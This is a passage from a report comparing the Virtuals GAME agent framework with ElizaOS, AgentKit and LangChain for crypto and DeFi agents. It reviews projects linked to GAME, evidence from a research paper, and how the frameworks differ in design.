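dylanburkey's proposed changes to the Python SDK meet the code test. They import the library, add an example agent that reports the weather, and include 79 tests that cover 94% of the library's code. They prove that an outside developer worked with GAME, but only on an example, not a product.

### Five projects linked to GAME

Illuvium, a crypto game studio, planned to use GAME for non-player characters, which are controlled by the game, but there is no sign that it released them. *Illuvium Team Cuts Wages To Extend Runway* (The Defiant, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the remaining team had taken another wage cut and was working almost entirely on Overworld, an online multiplayer game. The plans it reports include multiplayer combat, dungeon runs and creature capture, but no GAME characters. Illuvium may have dropped the characters or just stopped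 mentioning them. Overworld is also late. CoinMarketCap's *Latest Illuvium (ILV) News Update* (2026), a machine-written summary, cites an October report of a release in early 2027, although its own roadmap still lists December 2026.

AIXBT is a working agent that comments on crypto markets. Its token had 421,080 holders at the end of November 2025, according to Yu and colleagues, who list the agent under "Base (Virtuals)", its blockchain and launch platform. Some press reports also linked AIXBT to GAME. In The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH after hacker gained* (2025), the maintainer's account of the theft mentions a dashboard and a "simulation wallet". Neither is part of the GAME SDK, so the team apparently ran at least some software of its own. Without published code, outsiders can't tell what software chose the agent's posts.

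Hyperbolic, which rents out computing power, announced that it supports GAME agents as a partner of Virtuals, but it names no agent that uses the service. It also says GAME needs so much computing power that ordinary cloud providers are "prohibitively expensive". That doesn't fit the SDK, because the planning happens on Virtuals' servers. Hyperbolic could still be useful to a developer whose functions run their own models, for example to generate images.

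The other two projects are plans. Token Compass' *Virtuals Protocol and GAME Framework* describes a financial adviser that would ask users about their income, experience and tolerance for risk, then recommend investments. The company calls GAME the adviser's "brain" and writes as if the product already existed, but it shows no code or working version. It also claims that GAME uses reinforcement learning, a method of training models through rewards, but the documented SDK has no training step.

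Tranchevest's *GAME Framework by Virtuals* is a more detailed design, but much of it doesn't match GAME, so anyone who built from it would end up with a different system. Tranchevest puts the planning module in its own container on Amazon's cloud and expands ACP as "Agent Control Plane", a system for deploying and monitoring agents. Tranchevest also describes goat-sdk as a "Goal-Oriented Agent Toolkit" that plans and learns. In *Eliza*, a paper on the rival framework ElizaOS, Walters, Gao and colleagues (2025) expand GOAT as "Great Onchain Agent Toolkit" and use it for transactions across several blockchains.

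| Project | What exists | Link to GAME | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illuvium | Released games, with Overworld in development | A plan for game characters | Announcement |
| AIXBT | A working market commentator | A token on Virtuals | Working product, but GAME use unproven |
| Hyperbolic | A working computing service | A partner's offer of support | Integration, with no example agent |
| Token Compass | A white paper | A statement that GAME is the "brain" | Announcement |
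| Tranchevest | A design document | The name, with a different architecture | Announcement |

None of the five is a confirmed working product on GAME. Private projects may well exist, but nobody has published a reliable count. The only usage figures specific to GAME come from an online directory, AI Agent Toolkit, which lists the Virtuals Protocol framework as having more than 200 projects, 150,000 requests a day and about 20% of the market. The listing has no source or date and doesn't define the market. Even if the request figure is right, it is small. The sample X bot takes up to 1,440 steps a day, so about 104 such bots could make all 150,000 requests if each step counted as one.

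### What the framework teams told researchers

A May 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues provides the best available evidence of what agents on Virtuals did. It covers agents for decentralised finance (DeFi), which means trading, lending and similar services that run on smart contracts. All three authors work for crypto companies. Jay Yu and Danning Sui are at Pantera Capital, an investment firm, and Amy Zhao is at Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. Yu is also affiliated with Stanford University, and Zhao with IC3, an academic blockchain research group.

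The researchers began with 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI and identified 1,035 as DeFi agents. They chose ElizaOS and Virtuals for closer study because agents on both had public wallets, many users and tokens that were traded. They contacted core contributors to each and asked what the designers had intended, what the agents did, and how far the two differed. They don't report how many people they interviewed, and caution that the interviews aren't a representative sample.

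According to the paper, the Virtuals team said that most agents were basic API integrations, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". A basic integration might fetch a price from one service and post it on another. The team's answer is believable because it had little reason to play down its own platform, but it is an estimate that nobody checked against the agents' code. The paper's wording also varies, from "a substantial share" of visible agents in the abstract to "the vast majority" in the conclusion, so I would rely on the team's "most".

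This finding is about agents on Virtuals, whatever framework they use. The figure of more than 17,000 agents by September 2025 also covers any framework, because it counts launches on the platform. The paper blurs the distinction between platform and framework by listing "Virtuals" as the framework of three trading agents, Vader AI, Axelrod and Ribbita. The criteria for selecting those agents were a public treasury address, a traded token and visible trades, none of which identifies the software.

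Wallet records can't identify it either, because a blockchain checks the signature on a transaction but not whether a program or a person signed it. The paper suggests signed logs that link each decision to a trade, or a trusted execution environment, hardware that can prove which program it ran. Marino and Juels describe a partnership with the blockchain company Oasis that already lets developers run ElizaOS agents on such hardware. For a GAME agent, the developer's hardware could verify only the functions, because the planner runs on Virtuals' servers.

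Yu and colleagues also calculated that token holders had lost $191.7 million. The figure covers 925,323 wallets across 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, seven of which used ElizaOS. They left out Virtuals because people there must buy VIRTUAL before they can buy any agent token, so a VIRTUAL holding can't be matched to a particular agent. The loss figure therefore doesn't apply to Virtuals or GAME. Token buyers' losses also depend on when they bought and sold, as well as on anything the agent did.

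Neither team credited its framework with trading skill, which is the more useful finding for someone building a trading agent. The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said that successful agents had needed people with trading expertise. The ElizaOS remark may be out of date, because the study period ended in November 2025 and models have improved greatly since then. The Virtuals remark still matters because none of these frameworks comes with a profitable strategy.

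### GAME and ElizaOS

ElizaOS, the closest alternative to GAME, is an open-source TypeScript framework that became popular in October 2024 through ai16z, an investment project with its own trading agent. The project changed its name to ElizaOS in January 2025 to avoid confusion with the venture capital firm a16z.

Suppose a user asks an ElizaOS agent on Telegram to swap 10 USDC for ETH:

1. **Providers** add current information to the model's prompt, such as the wallet balance, the price and the recent conversation.
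2. The model chooses from a list of **actions**, and the code for the swap action makes the transaction.
3. **Evaluators** review the exchange afterwards and save useful facts, such as the user's preference for small trades.

GAME's state functions do roughly the same job as ElizaOS's providers, and its functions correspond to actions, but GAME has no equivalent of evaluators. The ElizaOS sequence starts when a message arrives and has no separate high-level planner. GAME's two planners better suit an agent that has to invent its own tasks, while the ElizaOS design suits one that mostly responds to people.

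The bigger difference is where these steps run. Walters and colleagues stress that every part of ElizaOS is ordinary TypeScript under the developer's control. If an ElizaOS agent keeps choosing the wrong action, the developer can read the full prompt and change it, whereas a GAME developer can't see the full prompt.

ElizaOS also gives developers a much wider choice of models than GAME, whose documented models are few and old. Developers name a provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, in the agent's settings and can switch when a better model comes out. I consider this the strongest argument for using ElizaOS for a new project in late 2026, because an agent's ability to choose the right function depends heavily on its model.

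Memory is another advantage of ElizaOS, which connects to a database, stores conversations and facts, and can search them by meaning. The sample code in the Eliza paper sets a conversation length of 32. GAME's full SDK leaves long-term storage to the developer.

Both frameworks leave blockchain transactions to plugins. Yu and colleagues counted more than 90 plugins in the ElizaOS registry, including ones for swaps on Solana and trading on the exchange Hyperliquid. Many ElizaOS agents can't trade because their developers never installed such a plugin. Developers who do install one need spending limits to protect the wallet, as they do with GAME. Walters and colleagues call validation and error handling essential for actions that involve money.

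A GAME developer relies on Virtuals' planning service, while an ElizaOS developer can switch model providers and keep running the existing code even if the ElizaOS project closes. This independence takes more work, because the developer has to run the database, pay for the model and install updates.

ElizaOS has had plenty of updates. In an automated report dated 22 February, ElizaOS (2026) counted 34 active contributors and 136 commits (saved sets of code changes) so far that month. NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v2.0.3* lists a stable release from May 2026. In the autumn, beam's *elizaOS/eliza* listed 159 contributors and a most recent commit from 13 days earlier, whereas GAME's Python repository hadn't changed since October 2025.

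ElizaOS may not be stable, however. According to its February report, several very large changes had been waiting a long time for review, which could delay a dependable release. Contributors proposed 35 sets of changes that month and merged 18. A developer should keep ElizaOS and its plugins at fixed versions and test each upgrade before using it on an agent that handles real money.

### AgentKit and LangChain

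Coinbase's AgentKit solves a narrower problem than GAME. It gives an agent tools for managing a wallet and using blockchain services, and the developer writes the logic that decides when to use them. Base's *Choosing a framework* recommends it for production agents whose developers want full control in TypeScript or Python. The guide's other option is OpenClaw, an assistant that works across several messaging services. The guide doesn't cover GAME, and it isn't neutral, given Coinbase's ties to Base.

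AgentKit and GAME can work together. A GAME function could call AgentKit to make a payment, and a developer who later replaced GAME could keep the wallet code.

LangChain is a general toolkit for applications that use language models. *The Framework Wars*, which Decentralised.co wrote with a researcher from the investment firm CMT Digital in early 2025, describes LangChain's main parts as chains, which link several model calls, and memory systems. It argues that general frameworks leave developers to assemble their own blockchain tools. That is a fair objection for a trading agent, though AgentKit can supply many of those tools. It hardly matters for an agent that answers customers' questions and occasionally takes a payment.

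LangGraph, from the makers of LangChain, lets developers organise an agent's steps as a graph. Walters and colleagues list it as supporting human involvement during a task, which GAME has no step for. Human involvement would help an agent that needs approval for large payments.

| | GAME | ElizaOS | AgentKit | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Planning tasks and choosing functions | Running social and chat agents | Giving agents wallets and blockchain tools | Building language-model applications |
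| Where the agent's logic runs | Virtuals' servers | The developer's program | The developer's program | The developer's program |
| Model choice | Five documented models | Many providers | The developer's choice | Many providers |
| Blockchain tools | Plugins | Plugins | Built in | Separate libraries |

In the last three columns, the developer's program usually still sends its prompts to an outside company's model.

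### Comparisons of performance

No controlled comparison of GAME with any of these alternatives appears to exist. The closest is a survey in the Eliza paper, in which more than 50 AI researchers and blockchain developers scored frameworks from 0 to 10. ElizaOS scored higher than GAME and the others on model providers, blockchain support, functionality and social media. But the makers of ElizaOS ran the survey, and it collected opinions rather than results from a shared set of tasks. They published it in January 2025, the month of GAME's rewrite, so some respondents may have judged the earlier, much more limited library.

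Decentralised.co's analysts scored five crypto frameworks, including ElizaOS, but left out GAME. They caution that GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, can reflect marketing more than quality, so the 19,000 stars that beam lists for ElizaOS aren't proof of its quality. Algithami compares more than 20 systems on 13 features, such as who holds the keys and how an agent recovers from errors. The comparison helps with design questions but doesn't measure how often an agent completes a job.

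A developer can run a small comparison of GAME and ElizaOS in a few days. Both should use the same functions and a model they both support, such as Llama-3.3-70B, and repeat each task several times. The developer can then count wrong functions, wrong arguments and failed requests. Running ElizaOS again with a current model would show how much accuracy is lost with GAME's older models.

### Which needs favour each framework

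GAME is worth trying for an experiment in which an agent pursues an open-ended goal and creates its own tasks. Its two planners come ready-made, and the developer can write in Python, which isn't ElizaOS's main language. The sponsored access to X could be another reason to use GAME, if a test confirms that it still works. GAME is a poor choice for a business that can't tolerate a sudden shutdown of the planning service.

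ElizaOS is the better choice for a TypeScript developer who wants a social agent with lasting memory, a current model and many existing plugins. AgentKit suits a team that already has an agent and only needs to give it a wallet. LangChain is better when most of the work doesn't involve blockchains.

Some agents don't need a framework. Decentralised.co raised this possibility in 2025, and it is more realistic now that models are better at choosing functions through their providers' own APIs. An agent with two or three functions may need only a short loop, a database and strict limits on what it can spend.
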